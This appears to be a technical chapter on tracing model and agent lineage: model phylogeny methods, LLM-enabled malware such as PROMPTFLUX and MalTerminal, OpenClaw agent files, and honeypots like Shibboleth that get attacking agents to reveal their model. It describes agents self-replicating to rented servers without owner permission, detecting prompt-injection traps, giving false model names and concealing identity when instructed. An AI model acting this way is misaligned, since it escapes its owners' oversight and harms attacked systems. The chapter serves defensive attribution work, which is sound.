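### PhyloLM: prompts as genes

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. They treated each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They gave each model 128 unfinished lines of mathematical text or computer code and had it continue each line 32 times, which took 4,096 short queries. Because models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers compared only the first four characters of each continuation.

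The similarity of two models is

S = (sum of P₁ × P₂) ÷ √((sum of P₁²) × (sum of P₂²))

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each model's tries that produced a given continuation, and the sums cover all continuations of all prompts. Suppose one model continues a prompt with "vote" in 24 of 32 tries and "gift" in the other 8, while another model produces each word 16 times. For this prompt alone, S is 0.5 ÷ √(0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.89. The distance between the models is −log S, here about 0.11, and neighbor-joining turns the distances into a tree.

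Yax and colleagues compared 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and most models appeared near others from the same family. The tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B with documented histories had the correct shape. With code prompts instead of mathematical ones, the shape was still correct but the root was wrong. The trees show every model as a leaf, so Mistral 7B looks like a relative of its descendants rather than their ancestor.

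Closed models caused a further problem because most are available only through a chat interface, which adds hidden text around the prompt. When Yax and colleagues put all the models in one tree, the chat models were together on one branch, and Mistral 7B queried through its maker's chat interface was not close to the same model queried directly. An agent's harness usually adds far more text than a chat interface, so the same model in two harnesses could easily look like two different models.

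The similarities also predicted about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores, even for families not used to fit the prediction. This helps in estimating ability, but it suggests that the similarities partly reflect how capable the models are. An agent that improved might therefore look less like its real relatives and more like other capable models.

### LLM DNA and the speed of evolution

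PhyloLM examines only the first few characters of a reply, while *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares whole replies from 305 models. It gives each model 600 prompts from six public datasets and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for replies with similar meanings. It then joins each model's 600 embeddings into one long list and uses a random projection to compress that list to 128 numbers, which the paper calls the model's DNA. Such projections approximately preserve the distances between the original lists.

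To test the method, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face listed as related from 83 random pairs. The best version had an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM. AUC is the probability that a related pair gets a higher score than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance. Random pairs are easy to reject, though, because the 305 models came from 153 organisations. When the researchers used only models that divide text into tokens in the same way, the best version's accuracy fell from 93% to 87%.

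Wu and colleagues also listed 15 pairs that the classifier labeled as related but Hugging Face did not. They argued that many were real relationships missing from the website's records, which is plausible for pairs within the Qwen series. But the list links a small coding model with Qwen3 in its name to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and to Meta's Llama 3. Without other evidence of shared weights, these links look more like false positives.

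The researchers then built a neighbor-joining tree of model families and placed its root at the midpoint. The tree broadly followed the families' release order, from early models such as Flan-T5 to recent versions of Llama and Qwen. Qwen and Gemma had longer branches than Llama, so Wu and colleagues suggested that these two families had evolved faster.

This conclusion is weak. A branch length measures an amount of change, so finding a speed requires dividing it by time. If Qwen did change faster, midpoint rooting may also have put the root in the wrong place.

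The distances are also a poor measure of how much a model has been trained. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model, its DNA moved by 0.69 with 10 examples and by 0.80 with 10,000, so a thousand times as much data increased the distance by only 16%. Some of the initial jump may be noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. A long branch in such a tree would therefore be weak evidence that an agent had been training itself rapidly.

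### Testing one suspected parent

PhyloLM and LLM DNA, like MalTree, connect every model to the others, related or not. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether a model descended from a suspected parent. They gave all the models the same random prompts and counted how often the suspected parent and each unrelated model, or control, chose the same next token as the model under investigation. The suspected parent passed only if it agreed significantly more often than every control.

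Suppose the model under investigation agrees with its suspected parent on 480 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 400. A z-test, which compares two proportions, gives a probability of about 0.0002 that chance alone would produce such a large gap. Nikolić and colleagues tightened the usual threshold of 0.05 to allow for several comparisons. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is 0.005, and the suspected parent passes because 0.0002 is well below that.

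They tested this on two collections of Hugging Face models, over 600 in total. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real parent-child pairs (its recall). Using only 500 prompts gave similar results when they were chosen because models tended to disagree on them.

On the larger collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a small difference in similarity becomes statistically significant. At 10,000 prompts, for example, agreement of 42% with one model and 40% with another would pass the test, although the difference might only reflect similar training data.

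The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, precision was 55% for a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% for a more varied one that included medical and coding models. Two coding models can resemble each other simply because they do the same job. To test a model trained for hacking, an investigator would need other hacking models as controls, and few may be available.

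Like a distance, the rate of agreement does not show which model is the parent.

### Why unrelated models can look like kin

A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation for similar replies, but the similarity can have causes other than descent. Distillation is especially misleading because it trains a student model to produce the words its teacher would. PhyloLM, LLM DNA and the test by Nikolić and colleagues all measure word choice, so they can place a student close to its teacher even when the two share no weights. Students of the same teacher may also look like siblings.

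In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another language model rated how similar the Qwen model's answers were to GPT-4o's on a scale from 1 to 5. On one set of prompts, the average rating rose from 3.55 after one pass through the training data to 4.22 after three. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same data.

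They also scored models from other companies. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, compared with 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. By this measure, Qwen-Max was almost as closely related to GPT-4o as that earlier version was. Lee and colleagues took high scores as a sign of distillation, but similar training data could also produce them.

Their other evidence came from prompts designed to make models reveal a false identity. Qwen-Max's answers often referred to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that its training data contained text written by Claude, though that text could have come from public web pages rather than deliberate distillation.

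Similar training data can make unrelated models look related, even when neither was trained on a teacher model's outputs. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained models with similar data could behave more alike than a model and its real derivative. Yax and colleagues found that Claude 3 and Google's Gemini models continued code in similar ways, and suggested that the companies had used similar training data or text generated by another model.

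Developers can make distillation easier to detect by adding a watermark, a slight preference for certain tokens that they can later test for. In one experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a Llama model trained on text from a watermarked model of another family picked up the watermark. The detector recognised 79% to 81% of the student's texts, depending on the teacher, and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of texts from students of unmarked teachers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a mark designed to pass to students. It offered a better trade-off between detectability and text quality than an ordinary watermark. But finding a watermark in a student's text shows only that the marked model was a source, not whether the student copied its weights or learned from its text.

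### Evidence from the order of training

Token probabilities allow a test in which similar training data cannot produce a false match. Models tend to memorize examples from late in training better than those from early in training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so another company could train on exactly the same examples without using the same order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore checked whether a suspect model gave higher probabilities to examples that came later in another model's training. They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training records. In all but six cases, the probability that a pattern this strong would arise by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test also indicates which model descends from the other, because a model that existed before the training data was shuffled cannot reflect the new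 order.

One version of the test needs only text, sometimes as little as a few hundred tokens, but the investigator has to repeat the last part of the original training several times with the data in different orders. It could help someone who has only an agent's messages, provided the agent runs on a descendant of a model whose training data and order are available.

### TRACE: inherited traces of fine-tuning

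Ogawa and colleagues used token probabilities to reconstruct whole family trees, showing which model descends from which. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the answers in the training examples more probable. A child model starts from its parent's weights, so it should inherit the increases from its parent's fine-tuning, while the parent should show no increase for tasks that only the child was fine-tuned on.

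For each example, they took the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of the correct answer, and averaged these values. The deviation from model f to model m on a task is

δ(f → m) = average over the task's examples of (m's value − f's value)

Swapping the models reverses the sign, so the deviation can show direction.

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a public model, R, on maths to make M, then fine-tunes M on translation to make T. Their average values might be:

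| Model | Maths | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| R | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| M | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| T | −1.3 | −1.6 |

T has forgotten a little maths but kept most of what M gained.

Ogawa and colleagues developed two methods for finding the parents. One of them, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model outscores the root by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, M's list contains maths, and T's contains maths and translation. A parent's list should be missing exactly one task from its child's list, so M is T's parent and R is M's.

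TRACE-Edge scores every possible link without using a threshold. The score is the largest deviation minus either the second-largest deviation or the absolute value of the lowest one, whichever is greater. A true parent should have one large positive deviation and others close to zero, which gives a high score. A grandparent has at least two large positive deviations, and a descendant has a negative one, so both score lower.

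| Possible link | Maths deviation | Translation deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → M | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| M → T | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0.8 |
| R → T | +0.7 | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| T → M | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

An algorithm then finds the directed tree with the highest total score. If the investigator knows that R is the root, the highest-scoring tree is R → M → T, with a total of 1.6. Making M and T both children of R gives 1.0, and R → T → M gives −0.6, so TRACE-Edge recovers the true history.

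### How well TRACE found the parents

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks, using five designs with five random seeds each. Four designs had seven models per tree and the other had nine. The researchers specified the root and tested the models with 100 examples per task, using either examples from the fine-tuning data or held-out examples from the same datasets.

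The table shows the share of models whose parent each method identified correctly. The similarity tree links models whose most likely next tokens agree most often.

| Method | Training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the root | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Similarity tree | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |

Choosing parents at random would have an accuracy of about 0.17 in a seven-model tree and 0.125 in a nine-model tree. Always naming the root as the parent is a stronger baseline, and both TRACE methods beat it comfortably when they had the training examples.

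The held-out results are much weaker. TRACE-Edge's lead over the similarity tree was only 0.05, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 across the trees. On trees based on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.233, worse than always naming the root. These trees all used LoRA. In a further test on a single tree design, with all the weights fine-tuned, the similarity tree scored 0.867 with held-out examples and TRACE-Edge only 0.500.

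The inherited signal seems to come mainly from memorised examples. The models showed the expected rise for an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases with training examples, but in only 11 with held-out examples, which is about what chance would give.

When Ogawa and colleagues did not specify the root, they estimated it by choosing the model whose values varied least between tasks, since repeated fine-tuning should make a model's performance more uneven. This method identified the root in 22 of 25 trees with training examples and in 15 with held-out examples. With the estimated roots, TRACE-Edge's accuracy was 0.710 on training examples and 0.475 on held-out examples.

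Access to the weights was far more useful than access to outputs alone. Reconstructing the trees from the distances between models' weights recovered every parent-child link in all 25, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

### Using these methods on wild agents

An agent attacking a server is unlikely to answer thousands of test questions, so defenders may have to identify its model from its actions. If investigators capture the weights, they can ask the model anything and calculate its output probabilities themselves. They could then use weight distances to find related models, and TRACE or MoTHer to suggest which descended from which.

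TRACE requires a list of every task used in fine-tuning. An agent that trained itself might have used records of its own break-ins. If those records are still on a seized disk, investigators could use them as training examples. Otherwise, they would have to write similar examples, and even if they guessed the tasks correctly, their results would be closer to the held-out ones.

TRACE also assumes that no generation is missing, which is unrealistic for agents that investigators catch only occasionally. If nobody had captured M in the earlier example, TRACE-Edge would make T a direct child of R. The low score of 0.2 might indicate a gap, but the method would still return a complete tree. TRACE cannot handle merged models either.

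Horizontal transfer can also create false ancestors. If somebody fine-tuned R on the maths and translation examples together, the resulting model could have almost the same values as T. TRACE would then probably name M as the new model's parent, even though that model never used M's weights. Agents that trained on each other's records could look like parent and child for the same reason.

If a captured model gave unusually high probabilities to an agent's private records, this would be good evidence that the agent or somebody else had trained the model on them. But the model might have memorised the records without becoming any better at breaking into new systems.

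## LLM-enabled malware and OpenClaw agents: tracing prompts and agent files

When an attacker rents a closed model, investigators cannot examine its weights, but they may recover the instructions the attacker sent to it. LLM-enabled malware, which calls a large language model (LLM) while it runs, usually contains those instructions in its file. An agent stores them in its agent files. These texts are short and readable, so they are easy to compare, but they are also easy to copy and rewrite.

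### Why malware carries prompts and keys

LLM-enabled malware can get some of its code from a model when needed, instead of containing all of it as ordinary malware does, so the code may differ on every computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes one example, PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator, but it sent prompts to a Qwen model on Hugging Face and ran the Windows commands that came back. One prompt was for commands to collect information about the computer, and another was for commands to copy the user's documents.

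LLM-enabled malware needs a prompt to give the model a task. It also needs an access key, because commercial providers answer only requests from recognised accounts. Both have to be in the malware file unless the malware downloads them.

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, used this weakness to search for LLM-enabled malware on VirusTotal. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format; OpenAI's, for example, contain a fixed identifier. As Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, the team looked for keys with YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns. A search of a year's files found over 7,000 samples with more than 6,000 different keys.

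According to *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025), most of these samples were harmless files that exposed somebody's key. The team therefore also searched programs for text that looked like a prompt, then used a language model to judge whether the text's purpose was malicious. This can find malware that needs no commercial key, such as PromptLock, a proof-of-concept ransomware program that sends prompts to an open-weight model running locally.

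A prompt can also look innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Google's Gemini model for code that downloads and runs a second program. Anyone who saw only the prompt would probably not think it malicious.

A shared API key can suggest that two malware samples have the same operator, much as a shared control server address does in Mirai, because samples with the same key used the same account. But PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and two criminals could obtain the same one. Providers can also cancel a key, which forces the operator to release a new version that works no better than the old one.

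A prompt is more like source code. The document-copying prompt in PROMPTSTEAL has no space after the comma in "Documents,Downloads". If the same slip appeared in another program's prompt, it would be good evidence of copying, just as shared programming errors were in Mydoom's descendants. A shared request for commands without markdown formatting would be much weaker evidence, because many programmers include something similar.

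### MalTerminal

SentinelLABS found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known LLM-enabled malware, by searching for prompts and keys. MalTerminal is a Windows program that lets its operator choose between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It then uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the code.

SentinelLABS concluded that MalTerminal was an early program because it contains the address of a retired OpenAI service. Such leftovers can show which of two related programs came first. However, the address dates only the code that contains it, and a later author could have copied that code without testing it.

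The researchers also found related Python scripts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some did the same thing as the Windows program. Others used GPT to check whether code was malicious, so the collection could be one developer's experiments with both attack and defence. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack.

If GPT-4 wrote the ransomware separately for each attack, the files left on two victims' computers might have little code in common. An analyst who compared only those files could miss the connection between the attacks. The program that requested the ransomware would be much better evidence because its prompts are fixed.

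HONESTCUE showed clearer signs of human development. Google Threat Intelligence Group found many samples, each slightly changed from the last, that the same user had submitted to VirusTotal, perhaps to test whether antivirus products would detect them. The group inferred that one person or a small team was developing the malware. A program that tested its own versions could leave a similar series, but HONESTCUE used Gemini only to write its second stage, not to update itself.

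### How much of this malware reaches victims

Public collections contain far more AI-related malware than defenders encounter. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found only 12 of its 405 initial samples on customers' computers. Most of the others were proofs of concept, security tests, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Some listed ransom addresses from which no one could recover a payment.

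None of the 12 samples that reached customers is described as calling a language model while it ran, so a search for prompts and keys might have missed them all. The largest group belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family whose developers had probably used a language model to write some of the code. Another sample was a fake recipe application.

Unit 42 counts seven FunkSec variants in the text but lists eight files, the number needed for a total of 12. The developers compiled them within six days, and the project names left in the files included Funksec, Darkzone and Darkfunk. Unit 42 considers this pace a sign of AI assistance, which is possible, but a programmer can easily compile a program more than once a day without it. The changing names also recall Schuchman's group, which often renamed its Mirai botnet.

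The low number of infections does not reliably indicate how common LLM-enabled malware is in late 2026. Although the study appeared in August 2026, its data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTSTEAL, and came from only one company's customers. The study does show that a large number of samples need not mean a large number of attacks.

### PROMPTFLUX: self-modification without improvement

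In early June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that requests code from Gemini to help it avoid antivirus software. It also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. Google's findings do not support describing PROMPTFLUX as the start of a self-improving population of programs.

In one version of PROMPTFLUX, the author had disabled the script's self-update function, but the script still saved Gemini's replies to a log file. Another version contained a prompt for rewriting the entire script every hour. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

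The hourly prompt told Gemini to act as an "expert VBScript obfuscator". The new script had to keep the decoy program, the access key and the instructions for the next rewrite. A successful rewrite would therefore look different but do the same thing, which Iliopoulos and colleagues would class as cryptic variation.

Such a change could still count as an improvement if it made the malware harder to detect. To test this, researchers would need to check that the old and new versions both worked, then scan them with the same antivirus products on the same day. Google does not report such a comparison or describe any step in which PROMPTFLUX tests a rewrite and keeps the better version.

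Without that step, repeated rewriting could make the malware worse. If each rewrite worked 95% of the time, as GHOST's did, and a broken script could not repair itself, only about 29% of the original copies would still have a working descendant after 24 hourly rewrites. Antivirus software might then remove the most recognisable survivors, and this selection would leave a population that was harder to detect, even though no script had measured its own performance.

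PROMPTFLUX requests the latest stable version of a Gemini model, so an update by Google could also improve the script's rewrites without any change to its file. An analyst who compared only the files would see no reason for the improvement.

An analyst can trace a series of rewrites by looking for the parts that every version needs. These include the API key and the rewriting instructions, because a version that loses either cannot produce another, just as a macro virus cannot spread without its copying command. Gemini might disguise them differently each time, but the analyst could run the script in a sealed environment and record the request it sends. The provider can also stop every copy from rewriting itself further by cancelling the shared key.

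### OpenClaw agents as collections of text files

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that attracted wide attention in early 2026. Its users can choose from many models and give each agent its own personality and instructions. The text that makes one agent distinct takes up about 50 KB. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB at two bytes per weight, or 20 million times as much.

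The files that distinguish agents on the same harness and model are in a folder called the workspace. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw adds several files from this folder to the text the model reads on every turn. The files include:

| File | Contents | Possible use in tracing |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and limits on behavior | Finding agents with a common original |
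| AGENTS.md | Working rules and priorities | Finding copied instructions |
| IDENTITY.md | Name and self-description | Linking sightings, though a name is easy to change |
| TOOLS.md | Details of the agent's environment, such as server names | Linking an agent to its owner's machines |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Tasks to check at regular intervals | Explaining the timing of its activity |

A captured disk can also show which models an agent has used. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) identifies a configuration file that names the current model and a session file that may show which model the agent used in each session. If an agent became more capable on the day its owner switched models, and SOUL.md had not changed, the new model would be the likely cause.

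Changes to the agent files are harder to attribute because OpenClaw agents can edit their own configuration. In an experiment with thirteen agents, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) denied them permission to edit SOUL.md, to prevent gradual changes in personality. If an agent lacked this permission, a person probably made any edits to the file. Otherwise, investigators would need command logs to tell whether the agent or a person made them.

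OpenClaw's limit on file length might help an analyst measure drift. By default, the harness shortens any workspace file longer than 20,000 characters before the model reads it. The omitted text has no effect unless the agent opens the file another way, so copying errors there could serve as a baseline, like those in the unused code of macro viruses. But most agents may not have a file that long.

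### Personality self-replicators

A personality self-replicator is an agent that copies its text files to another server and starts a new agent from them. It does not need to steal a model's weights because the new agent can use the same public harness and rent the same model.

Suppose an owner tells an OpenClaw agent to make a copy of itself. The agent uses the owner's cloud account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files to the server and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality and instructions. This is harmless if the owner is watching both, but an agent might do it without permission or continue after the owner has lost interest.

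The agent would then need somewhere to run and a way to pay for the model. It might use free hosting, its owner's payment details or money earned online. If many agents sustained themselves this way, those best at finding resources and copying themselves would become more common. Edits to their personality or memory files would create new variants, so the population could become better at spreading even if no agent planned it.

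The argument describes a threat that could emerge, but no one has observed such a population of agents. Early claims about what OpenClaw agents could do were unreliable. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each cut off an agent, although it might switch to another provider or an open-weight model. The expected harm is closer to that of computer viruses than to a takeover by models that can copy their own weights. The argument excludes personas that spread because people copy them.

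The main difficulty in tracking lineage is that how well an agent spreads may have little to do with its ability. One agent might have more descendants only because its owner's account had more credit. All the agents might also improve on the same day because the provider updated the rented model they run on.

### Comparing files by shared word sequences

Jaccard similarity is a simple way to compare two agent files. An analyst divides each file into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and counts how many sequences the files have in common:

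J = number of shared sequences ÷ number of different sequences in the two files together

Suppose one file has 50 distinct sequences, another has 60, and they share 40. Together they have 50 + 60 − 40 = 70 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 40 ÷ 70, or about 0.57. Identical files score 1, and files with no sequence in common score 0.

Paraphrasing lowers the similarity score quickly. In a file with 100 different five-word sequences, changing one word in the middle changes up to five of them. If all five change, the original and the edited copy share 95 of 105 sequences, for a similarity of 0.90. If an agent replaces every fifth word, no five-word sequence survives and the similarity falls to 0, even though four fifths of the words are unchanged and the instructions may mean the same thing.

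Common templates, by contrast, can make unrelated files look related. Suppose two strangers each add 20 original sequences to the same 80-sequence template. Their files share 80 of 120 sequences, for a similarity of 0.67. These files would look more closely related than the earlier pair, which scored 0.57, even if one file in that pair was copied directly from the other and then edited.

Removing the template first would correct this, as Cozzi did with library code before comparing botnets. The strangers' files would then have nothing in common. If 30 of the 40 shared sequences in the earlier pair also came from a template, the two files would keep 20 and 30 sequences, with 10 shared, and their similarity would fall from 0.57 to 0.25. The analyst would need the right template for each version of the harness, including unofficial versions.

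Similarity also falls when a copied file grows. If a copy of a memory file with 50 sequences keeps them all and gains 150 more, its similarity to the original is only 0.25. It therefore helps to also calculate what share of the smaller file appears in the larger one, which is 100% here. This doesn't prove which file came first, because an agent could instead have shortened the larger one.

### How often people and agents copy skills

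The best measurements of copying in 2026 concern skills. A skill is a set of instructions, often with some code, that gives an agent a new ability. Its main file is usually called SKILL.md. People share skills on GitHub and marketplaces such as ClawHub, and adding someone else's skill to an agent is a form of horizontal transfer.

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared skills using sequences of five words. Of 90,052 skills found by searching GitHub for SKILL.md files, 26.9% had an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 with another skill. The figure for 11,389 ClawHub skills was 5.4%. One skill for editing presentations appeared word for word in 41 GitHub projects.

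Some of the matches are weak evidence of descent. Several skills contained only an instruction to follow another file, which a framework had generated automatically. In other cases, a skill differed from its match only in version number and date. One such pair had a similarity of about 0.83, lower than the 0.90 for a pair in which somebody had added new abilities. A trivial edit to a short file can reduce the score more than a useful edit to a long one.

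Sha and colleagues also tried to find paraphrases with embeddings. At the same similarity threshold, the share of skills flagged as duplicates ranged from 49% to 93% across seven embedding models. When they checked the closest pairs by hand, they found different skills on related topics. They therefore relied on the word sequences, which can miss paraphrases, and described their result as a minimum.

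*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much more copying with a more elaborate detector, which compares two skills' descriptions, instructions and code separately, then combines the results. The researchers tested it on 300 pairs, including copies from GitHub with known origins and copies they had altered themselves. It found 81% of the 57 most extensively rewritten pairs, while MinHash, a fast way of estimating Jaccard similarity, found 19%.

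The detector could recognise a copy even when most of one part had changed. In one example, somebody had moved all 26 code blocks out of a security-testing skill and replaced much of the text with links. The description was almost unchanged, and the file still named the original author.

Zhu and colleagues applied the detector to 137,470 skills from one registry. Exact copies made up 14.6% of the collection, but 66.8% of skills had at least one apparent copy or close variant. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills came from different authors.

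The 66.8% figure is less certain than the one for exact copies. The detector considered about 5 billion pairs and reported 1.06 million matches. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would produce 500,000 false matches, nearly half the total. The original test had only 150 unrelated pairs, too few to rule out that error rate. The matches also joined 61,651 skills, 45% of the collection, into a single cluster. Chains of partial similarities probably connected skills that had little in common, since so many skills are unlikely to share one ancestor.

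The ClawHavoc malware campaign, which added more than 1,200 malicious skills to the OpenClaw ecosystem in January 2026, shows how a high similarity score can mislead an investigator. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed the campaign's password-stealing malware and found other skills that scored 0.94 to 0.96 for similarity to them. Most of these similar skills were harmless, because the attackers had inserted a small malicious command into copies of legitimate skills and left the rest of the text almost unchanged.

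Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their matches show similarity, not descent, and don't indicate the direction of any descent. Thousands of unrelated agents can install the same skill, so a shared skill, unlike a shared personality or memory file, is weak evidence that two agents came from the same parent.

### Copied messages on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence of copying between agents. Most agents on the site used OpenClaw. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed 128,906 posts and comments from the site's first three and a half days and found that 34.1% were exact duplicates. Seven messages accounted for 16.1% of the total. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates, but 79.4% of posts were original.

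Holtz also used individual words, instead of sequences, to measure the similarity of messages that were not exact duplicates. The average similarity was only 0.041, and 0.20% of the sampled pairs scored above 0.5. Holtz concluded that agents copied templates exactly and rarely adapted them.

These figures are consistent with a good deal of adaptation. About 85,000 different messages remained after duplicates were removed. If 0.20% of all possible pairs scored above 0.5, each message would be that similar to about 170 others on average, although a few large groups could account for most of those pairs. Two versions of one cryptocurrency advertisement were among the seven most copied messages, so somebody or something must have altered it.

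Comparing messages can't establish whether two agents are related, because unrelated agents can post the same advertisement and agents with identical personality files can write different comments. The copying on Moltbook shows how easily text passes between agents, but tracing their lineage would require their files.

### How much humans wrote

Moltbook's agents were also less independent than they appeared. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A security flaw let people post directly as any agent. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cautions that people may have imitated agents, so the posts are not reliable evidence that agents acted independently.

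Li tried to separate human from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook. An agent that posts only when it wakes should therefore post fairly regularly, while one prompted by a person can post at any time. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the times between an agent's posts by their average, which gives 0 for a perfectly regular agent.

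Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by humans (scores above 1). The remaining 29.9% were unclear. Li also traced six topics that had attracted wide attention, such as claims of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method can easily misclassify an agent. If an agent wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, its expected score is about 0.71, so it would probably fall in the unclear group. A single interruption can have a larger effect. Suppose an agent has 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length of a shutdown during the study. Its score is 1.44, well into the human range, although nobody prompted the agent. The calculation would therefore have to exclude the shutdown.

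Li used the same shutdown to check the classification. Afterwards, every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with people operating those agents closely, but even a fully autonomous agent needed a person to reconnect it, so the result may only identify the most attentive owners.

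Li also looked for signs of human influence in the content of posts and in the owners' profiles, but found that neither was significantly related to the timing. Li suggests that the three signals measure different kinds of influence, though one or more of them may not measure human influence well.

A regular heartbeat may help identify the harness from its behavior, but it does not show who wrote the agent's instructions. A person could use SOUL.md to instruct an agent to promote a cryptocurrency, then leave the agent alone for months. The timing of its posts would look autonomous, although every post followed a human plan. An agent that had rewritten its own SOUL.md could post on the same schedule.

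## Honeypot traps: identifying an attacking agent's model and harness

An agent's prompt and memory files help only an investigator who has captured them. A company under attack usually has only its server logs and can't use the query-based model trees, because it can't question the attacker's model. But it controls the services the agent is trying to break into, so it can add a decoy that an agent can use only by revealing something about itself.

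The first honeypots, or decoy machines, for AI agents used prompt injection, which plants instructions that a visiting model might follow but a human attacker would ignore. *Hunting for AI Hackers* reports that one such honeypot recorded over eight million interactions in three months but flagged only a handful of sessions as possible AI agents. In one of these sessions, the visitor followed the planted instructions and responded in 1.6 seconds on average. Another visitor also reacted to the instructions but often paused for more than 10 seconds, which is more typical of a person reading and typing.

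Newer models recognise this trick. Pasquini and colleagues planted a published injection that asked five models for their names, and none of the 30 attacks produced a true name. In nine attacks, the agent had already discovered that the name of the laboratory's machine contained the word "trap". In the other 21, every agent identified the text as an injection during the attack, and 12 concluded that the machine was a honeypot.

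### Making information the price of entry

Pasquini and colleagues' own system, Shibboleth (November 2026), instead withholds something the agent is trying to get until the agent reveals the information. The name comes from a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of the word revealed where they came from.

One of its traps imitates a server that holds keys and passwords for electricity substations. Before opening a session, the server requires the agent to state which model it runs on, as if this were a normal part of connecting. To obtain the keys, the agent then has to write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change. Agents running on the same five models gave their true model name in 14 of 15 attacks, and none treated the request as hostile at the time.

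Agents often gave false names first. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 named six older models before itself. Of the 15 models in the main test, 13 claimed at least once to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because that name is common in their training data. The researchers therefore made a list of retired models and placeholders, and accepted the first name not on it. This rule gave the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name.

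If an agent gave no acceptable name, Shibboleth used a text classifier, which works in three steps:

1. It breaks everything the agent wrote into sequences of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to sequences that occur in few texts.
2. It averages the results for the whole attack, which produces one long list of numbers.
3. It compares this list with the average list for each known model, after subtracting the average for all models so that only the differences count. The most similar model is the answer.

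The classifier alone identified the model correctly in 36% to 54% of runs, far better than the 7% expected from guessing among 15 models, but too low to identify a model from one attack. It recognised Grok-4.6 81% of the time and GLM-5.3 only 21%. Using stated names alone gave the correct model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the trap, and combining them with the classifier did so in 90% to 92%.

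Combined accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point when the researchers tested harnesses or types of attack left out of the classifier's training. Most of the answers came from names the agents stated, which need no training, so this result is weaker evidence that the classifier generalizes than it may seem. When the researchers told agents to conceal their identity, the stated names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still contained useful evidence about the model.

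The test covered few proprietary models because the most capable ones refused to carry out the attacks. The researchers could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security work.

### Probing the harness

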